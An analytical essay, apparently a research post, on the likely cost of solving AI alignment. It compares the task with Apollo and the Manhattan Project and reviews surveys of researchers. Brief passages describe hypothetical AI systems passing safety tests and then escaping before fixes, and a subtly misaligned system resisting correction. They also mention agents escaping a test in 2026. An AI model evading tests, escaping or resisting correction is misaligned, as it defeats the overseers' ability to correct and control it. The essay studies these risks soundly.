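### Is an idea missing?

Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from 100 years in the future that contains all the simple methods that work. He thinks people with this textbook could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. If he is right, the engineering is fairly cheap and nearly all the cost is in finding the methods.

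He doubted that funders could use money to find them quickly. He argued that funders could not pay celebrated researchers from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. Such people have usually proved themselves in fields where it is easy to tell good results from bad. In alignment they might not know where the real difficulties were, and neither they nor the funders could judge the work. He had slightly more hope for large rewards for good work already done.

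Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined the OpenAI team that Leike led, argued almost the opposite in 2023. He accepted an estimate of 300 full-time alignment researchers and compared it with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. He wrote that about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff worked on aligning superhuman systems. He thought an effort of that size and quality could not have built GPT-4, so its failure to solve alignment was almost no evidence that the problem was intractable.

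He wanted the best machine-learning researchers to work on alignment in billion-dollar projects, or perhaps compete for prizes of that size. They would design experiments that resembled the real difficulty, then improve their methods by trial and error, the way he thought deep learning had advanced. He gave the example of a technique for detecting, without human labels, whether a model is being honest.

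Yudkowsky and Aschenbrenner both use the same example from the history of neural networks. Each artificial neuron applies a function to its input, and for decades most networks used a complicated S-shaped curve. Researchers later found that a far simpler function, max(x, 0), works much better in networks with many layers. Yudkowsky takes this to show how long a field can go without a simple idea that works. Aschenbrenner lists it among the hacks that produced some of deep learning's biggest advances. Both readings are fair because the idea needed no deep theory but still took decades to catch on. Nobody knows how much sooner ten times as many researchers would have found it.

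One critic of Aschenbrenner's essay pointed out that capabilities researchers need only one way to make a system better, whereas alignment researchers have to find all the ways it could go wrong. Capabilities researchers can also try something, see at once whether it works and start again if it doesn't. Even many excellent machine-learning researchers might make slow progress without that feedback.

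Barak argues that AI safety, like computer security, needs many imperfect layers of defence rather than one brilliant idea, in the hope that one layer will stop what another misses. Much of the work is building and adopting these defences. For example, researchers knew by 1996 that MD5, a method of checking whether data has changed, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020. Barak wants companies to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their compute to safety.

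This is a good argument for spending money now on monitoring and testing, but it is weaker evidence that no new ideas are needed. Barak wants AI systems to follow detailed specifications even when adversaries supply some of their inputs, and he admits that nobody yet knows how to do this. Several smaller discoveries may be easier to make than one large one, but funding can't guarantee those either.

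Yudkowsky has not become more hopeful since. In a 2025 book, he and Soares argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they called for an international halt. In a 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner still considered the technical problem solvable, though he worried that AI rapidly improving AI could leave too little time to solve it.

Research since then partly supports both sides. AI agents working by trial and error have reduced many well-understood faults, as Aschenbrenner would have expected. But Leike's group has made slow progress on fuzzy tasks, which could mean that an idea is missing, or only that the group needed more than a year.

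Suppose that solving the problem depends on a missing idea, and that the chance of somebody finding it is 3 percent each year. The chance of finding it within 20 years is 46 percent. If doubling the field's funding raises the yearly chance only to 3.3 percent, the 20-year chance rises to 49 percent. If doubling the funding raises the yearly chance to 6 percent, the 20-year chance rises to 71 percent. Yudkowsky's doubts about hired talent suggest something like the smaller gain, and Aschenbrenner's optimism suggests the larger one. These numbers are invented, and no experiment so far has measured how much funding changes the chance of finding such an idea.

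In either case, somebody will almost certainly find the idea if the search continues for long enough, so the missing-idea argument barely raises the probability that the problem is unsolvable at any price. It does justify a large probability that nobody can say in advance what a solution will cost, perhaps a half or more for someone who finds Yudkowsky persuasive. For more than 50 years, nobody has been able to say what it would cost to solve P versus NP.

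## What do past large projects suggest about the size of the task?

Governments have paid for huge, difficult technical projects before. People who think a large budget could solve AI safety often point to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to Apollo. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, is a smaller and more recent case.

### Three projects in comparable units

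| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Human Genome Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–46 | 1960–73 | 1990–2003 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $25.8 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Cost in 2025 dollars | $32 billion | $190 billion | $6 billion |
| Share of US GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | Below 0.01% |
| Workforce | 130,000 | 433,000 | 2,800 researchers |

The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives the cost of the Manhattan Project and the first two shares of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* rebuilds the Apollo total from the budgets NASA sent to Congress at the time. The American institute that led the genome project puts the project's cost at about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The 2025 figures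 are rough adjustments for general price inflation.

The workforce figures are harder to compare. The historian Alex Wellerstein gives about 130,000 for everyone involved in the bomb project. The 433,000 figure is the peak for all of NASA, including its contractors, and the 2,800 researchers are those who shared authorship of the finished genome sequence.

All three projects look affordable compared with the money that may soon be available. The $187 billion in Anthropic's public benefit fund and its founders' pledges is almost as much as Apollo cost, though much of it may go to other causes. Based on the rough estimates given earlier, philanthropists and the leading companies probably spent $270 million to $450 million on technical safety research in 2025. The Human Genome Project averaged about $440 million a year in 2025 dollars, so the safety field may already be spending at that rate.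 *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts Apollo's peak spending at about $42 billion a year, roughly 90 to 150 times what the safety field spends.

### Why the quoted figures differ

People arguing about AI cite two figures for the size of the Manhattan Project, $24 billion and $122 billion. The first is the project's total cost, adjusted for inflation. The second is a one-year figure from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). Berg and Ho took the project's share of GDP in its most expensive year and applied it to today's economy. They also give $244 billion for the peak of the Apollo period, but that corresponds to the 0.8 percent of GDP that went to all of NASA, and Apollo received about half of that.

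A project's cost can also be measured as a share of the economy. The Manhattan Project cost about 1 percent of one year's American GDP in the mid-1940s, and the same share today would be roughly $300 billion. Dreier made the same calculation for Apollo, year by year, and got $641 billion for the 2019 economy, or about $900 billion for today's. These figures are much larger than the price-adjusted totals and show how much the country was willing to give up. The price-adjusted totals are closer to the budget a similar project would need, but they understate the cost of hiring as many people now, because wages have risen faster than prices since the 1940s.

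Estimates of Apollo's cost also vary because they include different things. The Congressional Research Service used a NASA dataset that totals $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Dreier warns against using this dataset, which shows no spending on the Saturn I rocket before the 1964 fiscal year, although the rocket first flew in 1961. His own total of $25.8 billion also covers buildings, salaries and the tracking network, and is within 2 percent of what NASA reported to Congress in 1973.

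The other reason is the choice of price index. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* uses an index of aerospace costs to convert the same $25.8 billion into $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Adjusting for general inflation instead gives the $190 billion in the table, which is close to the $200 billion that Dearnaley uses when he argues that an Apollo-sized safety programme would be affordable.

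### How much of the Manhattan Project was research?

People often claim that research and development made up only about 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, which would mean that nearly all the money went on putting ideas into practice. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $1.89 billion of spending up to the end of 1945, including $69.7 million, or 3.7 percent, under "research and development."

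The "research and development" line leaves out a lot of research. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, has a separate line of $74.1 million, or 3.9 percent. Clinton Laboratories, which ran a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, accounts for another 1.4 percent. The three together come to 9 percent. This total is probably still too low, because engineers must have solved many problems while building factories of a new kind. The accounts also class 91 percent of the "research and development" line as plant and only 9 percent as operations, so the heading may not mean what a modern reader would expect.

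Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 percent of the project's spending went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium for the bombs. He argues that the project was more a feat of industrial production than of scientific research. German scientists were not very far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to building an industry around it.

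Research made up 4 to 9 percent of the Manhattan Project's total cost, or between $1.2 billion and $2.9 billion in 2025 dollars. A safety effort with the same proportions might find its methods for a few billion dollars and spend tens of billions applying them. But the project's accounts begin in the 1940s, so they exclude the decades of university research that had already taught physicists around the world about chain reactions and the basic ideas behind reactors.

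### Counting years of work

Comparing projects by labour instead of money avoids the problem of inflation. In *How hard a problem is alignment*, Dearnaley compares AI safety with three marks on Olah's difficulty scale. He takes one of them, "steam engine", to mean only the work of making steam engines safe.

| Problem | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
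| Rocketry, up to the end of Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP | 55 years so far | 3,000–6,000 so far |
| AI safety | 25 years so far | 3,600–27,000 so far |

Dearnaley got these numbers by asking language models to search for evidence and make rough estimates, so they need checking.

Apollo is the easiest project to check. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives 10,000 civil servants and 36,500 contractor employees in 1960. NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* gives a peak of 433,000 people, including those at universities, falling to 243,000 in 1969 and 126,000 in 1974. If the peak came in 1966 and the numbers changed steadily between these years, NASA and its contractors did about 3.1 million person-years of work from 1960 to 1972. That is close to the language model's estimate of 3.2 to 3.6 million for NASA from 1958. It also implies a cost of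 about $16,000 per person-year, which is plausible for the 1960s.

But many of these people were not working on the Moon landings. Apollo was never more than 60 percent of NASA's effort, according to *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976), so it took at most about 1.9 million person-years. Dearnaley's figure is about right for American rocketry as a whole but nearly double the figure for Apollo alone. Even 1.9 million person-years is more than 60 times his highest estimate for steam-engine safety.

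The steam-engine estimate is less reliable. Most of it is 10,000 to 20,000 person-years of boiler inspection, based on 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years. Even 500 inspectors would have worked 22,500 person-years in that time, unless there were far fewer of them at the start. Inspection also isn't research. Without it, the model's other figures total only 2,600 to 9,500 person-years, which AI safety may already have passed.

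Dearnaley took his range for AI safety from the lowest and highest of several widely differing estimates. McAleese's headcount can be used to check it. If the field grew by 21 to 26 percent a year to reach 600 people in 2025, it had done about 2,900 to 3,500 person-years of technical work by then. Dearnaley also wanted to include academics and people who work on safety part-time, so his total should be higher, but 27,000 would be about eight times as much. The lower half of his range seems more likely.

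### What the comparison implies

Dearnaley then asks how far the other fields had got after the same amount of work. Steam-engine safety had received 3,600 person-years of work by about 1870, when engineers had improved the safety valve and physicists had worked out much of thermodynamics. Between 75 and 88 percent of the labour was still to come. By 10,000 person-years, in the 1880s, the work was nearly done. Dearnaley doubts that AI safety is that far along, so he thinks it is probably harder than making steam engines safe.

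Rocketry reached 27,000 person-years in about 1954. By then, an American test missile had flown 200 miles, and most informed observers would have said a Moon landing was decades or generations away. AI safety seems to him further along than rocketry was then, so he thinks it is probably easier than Apollo. He admits this is a gut feeling and that he cannot rule out a task of millions of person-years.

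Dearnaley's own example is a reason to distrust such feelings, since the landing came 15 years after 1954, much sooner than those observers would have guessed. He also cites investors' large bet that companies can build AGI and control it, but share prices are poor evidence about safety because investors can make money from better AI for years before anyone learns whether people can control a superintelligence.

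Dearnaley estimates that mathematicians have put about as much labour into P versus NP as researchers have put into AI safety, and several hundred times less than Apollo took. He guesses, "very arbitrarily", that solving it might take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in total. A government could easily pay for that much work, but very few people are able or willing to do it, and so far they have mostly learned which approaches fail. Dearnaley uses these figures to argue that the upper part of Olah's scale measures the need for a new way of thinking as well as labour.

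Dearnaley argues that putting AI safety in this class requires believing that most current work will not help with superintelligence and that hardly anybody is pursuing the missing advance. He finds this a little implausible because safety in most industries comes from adding many layers of precautions. He accepts that the field may still lack some body of knowledge as basic as thermodynamics was for steam. By his figures, thermodynamics took only 500 to 1,200 person-years, a few percent of the work on steam-engine safety, yet engineers could not have done the rest well without it.

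### Does AI safety resemble these projects?

The atomic bomb and the Moon landing relied on existing science. Physicists knew why a chain reaction should work, and rocket engineers had known their field's basic equation since 1903. Important gaps remained. Some scientists feared that astronauts would sink into the Moon's surface, so NASA sent 21 robotic missions in seven years, at a cost of about $12 billion in today's money. NASA could send these missions because it knew exactly what it needed to find out. Safety researchers can run similar tests for known faults in current models, but they have no theory that predicts how a much more capable system will behave.

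It was also easy to tell whether the Manhattan Project and Apollo had succeeded, because people could see whether the bomb exploded and whether the astronauts came home. The genome project's end was less clear. Its leaders declared it complete in 2003 with about 8 percent of the sequence missing, and other researchers filled the gap only in 2022. Success in AI safety is harder to judge than in any of these projects, because a model that passes every test may still have faults that the tests miss.

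American research on energy technology may be a better comparison in this respect. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the government spent $118 billion on it between 1974 and 2008, in 2008 dollars, which is more than its figure for Apollo. The programme had no single moment of success. It aimed at a variety of energy sources, commercial viability and environmental protection, and these goals sometimes conflicted. Private companies also had to want the results, whereas the government was its own customer for bombs and Moon rockets. AI safety has the same two difficulties, since researchers disagree about what alignment means and companies must accept the cost of using the results. People who use past projects to predict a new one tend to remember Apollo and forget synthetic fuels, which the American government backed in 1980 and abandoned in 1986.

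The earlier projects could also survive failures. Three Apollo astronauts died in a fire on the ground in 1967, and one of the seven attempts to land on the Moon failed, but NASA carried on. The Manhattan Project developed both uranium and plutonium because nobody knew which would work, and it built heavy-water plants as a backup it hardly needed. The one question it could not get wrong was whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and physicists calculated before the first test that it would not. They could settle this on paper because they understood the physics, whereas alignment researchers lack a comparable understanding of AI systems.

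The Manhattan Project and Apollo also differed from AI safety research in that each succeeded by finishing before a rival. The Manhattan Project's leaders feared a German bomb, and Apollo's leaders feared a Soviet Moon landing. A safety project could finish its research and still fail if another company built a superintelligence first or ignored the results. These differences make Apollo's price a poor estimate of what AI safety would cost. It shows only that a rich country can afford such a sum.

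### Could a steam-engine problem still be fatal?

The post *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that people would probably die even if the technical problem were fairly easy. In one of its scenarios, a company aligns a system that is almost powerful enough to kill everyone by finding and correcting its faults, then scales up. The same methods fail on the larger system. A little tinkering would fix the problem, but the system is clever enough to pass the tests, and it escapes before anyone can make the changes.

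In another scenario, the company knows how to make its system safe but skips the work because a competitor is close behind. A solution would then cost little, but people would still fail to pay for it in time. The author's rough guess is that misaligned AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence.

One critic in the comments said Cugnot's vehicle without brakes is not a fair comparison. Like Barak, this critic expects that if current approaches work, superintelligence will be a larger version of systems that developers have already built. New faults could appear at any step, but that does not make a fatal one likely at every step. Another critic, who works on alignment and considers the risk unacceptable, pointed out that a plan can be far too dangerous even if it is more likely to succeed than to fail.

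A third commenter asked what would happen if the first capable system were imperfectly aligned but wanted to improve. It might treat its remaining faults as bad habits and help people remove them. Someone replied that this works only if developers have given the system the right goal. A system with a slightly wrong idea of human flourishing would correct its mistakes in pursuing that idea, but would keep the idea and resist people who tried to change it.

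The critics have the stronger argument about probability, since the post shows how people could die but not that they likely would. The post is right, though, that how much effort a problem takes is separate from how dangerous it is. A boiler explosion in 1850 killed the people nearby, and everyone else could learn from it. Part of the 15,000 to 30,000 person-years went into learning from such accidents, and a field that cannot risk accidents would have to learn the same things more slowly or at greater expense.

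### How far first estimates miss

Projects also tend to cost more than their planners expect. The researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects. In a 2023 book, *How Big Things Get Done*, he and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5 percent of them kept to both budget and schedule, and only 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. The average cost overrun was 120 percent for nuclear power stations, 73 percent for information technology projects and 1 percent for solar power projects.

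About 18 percent of the technology projects went over budget by more than half, and the average overrun in that group was 447 percent. A safety project with a budget of $10 billion would cost about $17 billion if its overrun matched the average for all the technology projects, and about $55 billion if it matched the average for that group.

The Manhattan Project did worse than any of these averages. Its planners first expected to spend $148 million by 1944, and the final cost was about 15 times that. Falling sequencing costs helped the Human Genome Project finish two years early and for less than the planned $3 billion. Flyvbjerg attributes solar power's good record to its identical panels, which let builders improve by repeating the same task. Reading DNA is similarly repetitive. Some safety work is too, such as training away one known fault after another, but inventing a way to supervise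 a superintelligence is not.

These percentages are of limited use for AI safety as a whole. Flyvbjerg measures overruns against the budget planners had when they decided to go ahead, and by then they usually had a design. Nobody has a design for solving alignment, so there is no budget to adjust. His data are more useful for parts of the work that people can already specify, such as a secure data centre.

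### Proposals for a safety megaproject

In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the policy analyst Samuel Hammond proposed that the American government bring together the leading AI companies, make them disclose their plans in confidence and compel them to collaborate on safety research. The government would also build highly secure data centres with no connection to outside networks, where companies would have to train and test their riskiest models. Academics would get access to the inner workings of large models, and government departments would get a place to train their own.

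Hammond divides AI development into three levels of risk. Most commercial work would continue as before, companies building somewhat more powerful models would disclose their plans and accept outside audits, and the most dangerous training would happen only in government facilities. He compares the Manhattan Project's $24 billion with an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4, so the same money would have paid to train 120 such models.

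Much of that money would pay for models more powerful than companies could yet afford to build, including ones that might be dangerous. Hammond wants researchers to see problems years before they appear in products. If alignment proved as hard as the pessimists think, the government would have firm evidence for stopping development. The project would answer the complaint that the most informative experiments have to wait for stronger models, but it would also create those models sooner, and Hammond admits that it could accidentally produce a superintelligence. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 showed that AI agents can escape from a test, although a data centre with no outside connection would be harder to escape.

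In November 2024 an American congressional commission recommended a Manhattan-style programme with a different aim, to build AGI before China does. Berg and Ho calculate that such a project, by pooling the country's AI chips, could train a model with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend. That could cancel out the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain for safety research by slowing down.

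One objection to a safety megaproject is that it needs a technical roadmap first. By 1962, NASA was spending 90 percent of its money on outside contractors, but it kept enough experts to plan its projects, write detailed specifications and check the results. Nobody can yet write a specification for scalable oversight that a contractor could follow. A project that hired thousands of people without such a specification might fill their time with tasks that are easy to define, such as improving scores on tests for known faults.

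NASA could also draw on aircraft and missile companies, which already employed people with suitable skills. This helped its workforce of civil servants and contractors grow from about 46,500 in 1960 to some 411,000 in 1965, or 55 percent a year. Even at that rate, the AI safety field would need about 15 years to grow from 600 people to Apollo's peak workforce. Dearnaley wants the field to more than double its growth rate of roughly 20 percent a year, which would be fast but still slower than Apollo's growth.

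Supporters can reply that a project can produce its own roadmap. NASA studied a crewed landing in 1959 and 1960, so it had an answer ready when President Kennedy asked in April 1961 whether America could beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. Spending on Apollo rose from $57 million in 1960 to more than $3 billion a year by 1964. A safety programme could likewise start by spending a few hundred million dollars on competing plans, then expand once one looked workable. That would cost far less than building the data centres first, but it would only help if somebody could tell which plan was good.

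The Manhattan Project may also be the wrong wartime model. Gross and Sampat (2022) point out that policymakers often invoke it rather than the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the American agency that started the work on atomic fission along with dozens of other programmes in weapons and medicine. An agency like that can fund many approaches without knowing which will succeed, so it suits AI safety better than a single large project while researchers still disagree about what to build.

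## What do surveyed experts say?

Several groups have surveyed people who work on AI safety, who may have a better sense of how much work is left than we could get from any comparison with Apollo. The most recent survey of the field's leaders took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. The published results cover the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers.

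### What the field's leaders would fund next

Half of these attendees put the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25 percent or more, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Their median date for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various threats "on the current margin". On a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), answers averaged +0.78 for the threat of people using AI to seize power and −0.14 for the threat of misaligned AI taking over. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. Fifteen percent of attendees chose technical safety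 research when asked to pick up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. It ranked tenth out of 14, well behind advocacy and policy.

These answers are about marginal returns. An attendee might have ranked technical research low because they thought it already gets most of the money, it lacks people rather than funds, or political decisions now matter more. The question was also ambiguous. One critic suspected that some attendees had voted to expand every area, while others had assumed a fixed budget and felt they had to rate some areas lower.

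The organisers listed the claim that talent, not funding, is the binding constraint among widely shared views, which they drew from memos that attendees had written for the summit. The claim did not come from the survey, whose published questions covered risk, timelines and priorities, and nobody counted how many attendees agreed with it. An AI system wrote most of the published summary, though the organisers checked its claims. The statement about talent is therefore weaker evidence than a vote would have been, even if most attendees would have voted for it.

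The same critic thought the invitees represented perhaps 30 percent of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. He also objected that before the poll, widely read memos had promoted the threat of human takeovers. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

### Is alignment research on track?

Alignment researchers seem to doubt that current work will be enough. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports the views of about 125 of them in 2024. AE Studio, which also does alignment research, recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums and donated $40 to charity for each eligible reply. Because anyone in the field could respond, the survey has no response rate.

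Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They generally disagreed that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI arrives. They also doubted that existing research covered the range of plausible approaches well.

Whether alignment is "on track" depends on both how much work is left and how much time is available. Someone who thinks alignment needs another 20 years of research will disagree with the statement if they expect AGI in ten years and agree if they expect it in 30, although the research would cost the same in both cases. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, so they were not pessimistic simply because they thought time had almost run out.

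The respondents' doubts about coverage are more informative about bottlenecks, because they suggest there are approaches that additional researchers could try. AE Studio draws the same conclusion, but it has an interest in doing so because it specialises in neglected approaches. The respondents were most enthusiastic about testing models and studying their internal workings, which are already popular, and least enthusiastic about theory. They may therefore agree that the field should be broader without agreeing on what to add.

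The sample was also fairly junior. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, and about 60 percent had been in the field for less than two years, although 18 percent said they led or helped lead an organisation.

AE Studio also asked respondents to predict their colleagues' opinions. Respondents correctly guessed which research directions were popular, but wrongly thought that most of the field expected AGI within five years. This is a reason to be careful with any claim about what the field believes, including the one about talent, until a survey has tested it.

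### How much would an Apollo-sized effort help?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI came closer to asking about a specific amount of work in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. In May 2021, he sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 44 of them (about 38 percent) replied.

He first asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same loss was to result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20 percent for the first question and 30 percent for the second, and the averages were about 30 and 40 percent.

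To define enough research, Bensinger asked respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world that had made a huge effort, for example by having 10,000 top researchers work together for 200 years before AGI arrived. That example amounts to two million person-years of work, which would take the field's 2025 workforce of roughly 600 technical researchers about 3,300 years. Apollo took at most 1.9 million person-years.

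The median respondent therefore saw a one in five chance that the future would be drastically worse for lack of an Apollo-sized effort. This is an estimate of the effort's value, not of a solution's cost. Bensinger did not ask whether a hundredth of the work would bring nearly the same benefit, or whether some problems would remain even after two million person-years.

Respondents also interpreted the scenario in different ways. One said that a civilisation able to pause everything for such a project would already have enough slack to avoid most of the risk, so the benefit would come partly from time and self-restraint. Another answered 15 percent, assuming the researchers would hand a blueprint to whoever built AGI, but would have answered about 30 percent if the researchers built AGI themselves.

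Large gaps between a person's two answers are also hard to interpret. Someone who answered 26 and 66 percent gave three reasons: developers might apply a solution badly, safe systems might always be less capable, or alignment might be impossible. Someone else answered 20 and 90 percent because they thought technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Averages hide the difference between the first person's gap, which includes some chance that no budget is enough, and the second person's, which is mostly about everything else people must get right.

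### What do AI researchers in general think?

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers, and 2,052 (10 percent) replied. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

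In this round, 72 percent wanted more or much more AI safety research. The share was 70 percent in the 2023 round, as The Decoder reported, and 47 percent in 2016. A separate survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that 68 percent wanted AI safety to have more priority than it had at the time.

This support has lasted while the field has grown, which is mild evidence that AI researchers still see useful safety work to be done. But "more" doesn't specify an amount, so a person who would raise spending by 10 percent and a person who would double it could give the same answer. Because "today" refers to a larger field in each survey, a respondent in late 2024 was also asking for an increase from a higher level than earlier respondents were.

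Respondents may also have different work in mind. In the 2021 survey, AI safety included making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following their operators' intentions. Much of the ordinary engineering at an AI company would fit that description.

Most AI researchers don't seem to think safety research requires slower progress in AI. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a slower one, 34 percent a faster one and 29 percent the current one. If the same kinds of people answered this question and the one about safety research, at least 38 percent wanted more safety research but not a slowdown.

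AI Impacts has also shown some respondents Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI could be dangerous. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) records that the 2016 survey asked whether the argument "points at an important problem". In 2023, 41 percent called the problem very important, according to the commentary *AI Impacts Survey: December 2023 Edition*. The commentary calls it crazy not to rank the problem among the most important in the field. A reader replied that, as the saying goes, a problem is important only if "you have a reasonable attack" on it. On that view, researchers might rate alignment as less important because nobody knows where to start, even though that is when solving it could be most expensive.

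In other questions in the series, respondents compare the difficulty of this problem with that of other problems in AI. Their answers cannot give a cost either, because "harder" could mean harder than a problem that takes one doctoral student a year or harder than one that has occupied thousands of people for decades.

### Who answers, and what do they want?

People who choose to work on AI safety differ from other AI researchers before anyone asks them about resources. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for five of them:

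| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

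Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, so the exact averages mean little. The gaps are still large, so a survey's result on how much safety work the world needs will depend heavily on how many safety researchers it includes.

Leaving them out would create a different problem. Field found that 58 percent of all respondents had never heard of scalable oversight or had only heard the term. Those respondents would struggle to estimate how many years of work it needs.

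Selection probably also narrows the range of views inside the field. People who think alignment is trivial, or are sure it is impossible, have little reason to work on it. Safety researchers are therefore likely to place the problem in the middle of Olah's scale, whatever its real difficulty.

The surveyed experts also have an interest in the answer. A safety researcher's salary may depend on donors believing that more money would help, and heads of research organisations usually want to hire. People at AI companies may prefer to believe that the problem is under control. But self-interest doesn't explain everything, since few of the summit's attendees wanted to prioritise technical research even though it is part of their field.

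The wider surveys also miss some important people. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences it samples from. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about AI's potential.

The 72 percent figure could be far off, because only 10 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted replied. If only half of the other 90 percent wanted more safety research, the true share would be about 52 percent. There is no particular reason to think this is the case, but it is possible with so few replies.

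O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that when AI Impacts asks researchers for the probability of human extinction, the question hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other concerns. In the summer of 2024, their team at University College London invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to a survey and analysed 4,260 replies, or 4.3 percent of those invited. The 7.6 percent response rate they report matches the number who started the survey.

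They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk and another 4 percent alignment and control, while 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. A researcher can worry most about misinformation and still think extinction is a serious possibility, so these answers do not contradict AI Impacts. But the answers suggest that many of the 72 percent who want more safety research may want work on problems other than existential risk and alignment.

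The wording of a question matters more for some topics than for others. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the date by which machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task. They gave 2098 when asked when AI could automate every occupation, although the two events sound almost the same. By contrast, AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four versions of its 2023 question about extinction or similar outcomes got similar answers, with a median of 5 percent for three and 10 percent for the other. Answers about cost would probably depend on wording more as the dates did, because they have no natural upper limit.

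### A survey question about the total cost

None of these surveys asked for the total cost of solving AI safety, and it seems no other survey has either. The closest is a study by MIT researchers, described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, of how much cost-effective countermeasures could reduce the risks from AI. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk, first as things stood and then with those countermeasures in place. They thought 18 of the risks had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With countermeasures, the number fell to five, one of which was AI with dangerous capabilities.

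A survey could ask about cost directly, in words like these:

*Suppose that nobody builds a superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely. Count the problem as solved when a competent developer could build superintelligent agents and use their main abilities with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI systems take control against their designers' intentions.*

1. *What is the probability that no amount of research could achieve this?*
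2. *Assume that it is achievable. How many person-years of human research will it take from January 2027 onwards? Give three numbers: one that the true figure has a 10 percent chance of falling below, one with a 50 percent chance and one with a 90 percent chance.*
3. *How much will the compute for this research cost, in 2026 dollars? Include the compute that AI systems use when they do the research, but not the cost of models that companies would train anyway. Give the same three numbers.*
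4. *If money and staff were unlimited, how many years would the work take? Give the same three numbers.*

The question uses Carlsmith's definition of the alignment problem to set what counts as solving it, with an arbitrary limit on the risk. Repeating the question with a limit of 1 in 100 would show how much the cost depends on that limit. The question also assumes that nobody builds a superintelligence first, which removes the deadline that complicates AE Studio's question. The number of years needed with unlimited effort measures the length of the serial work, meaning the steps that must be done one after another.

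Respondents who expect AI systems to do most of the research can give a low number of person-years and a high compute cost. The question covers only future work, so a total would also have to include the work the field had already done by the end of 2025, about 3,000 person-years.

Respondents need a separate answer for "impossible" because no finite number of person-years can express it. For example, a respondent might give a 15 percent chance that the problem is impossible and a median of 60,000 person-years if it is not. Together, these answers imply a probability of 0.85 × 0.5, or about 43 percent, that 60,000 person-years would be enough. If the survey asked only for a median number of person-years, some respondents would ignore the chance of impossibility and others would raise their number to allow for it.

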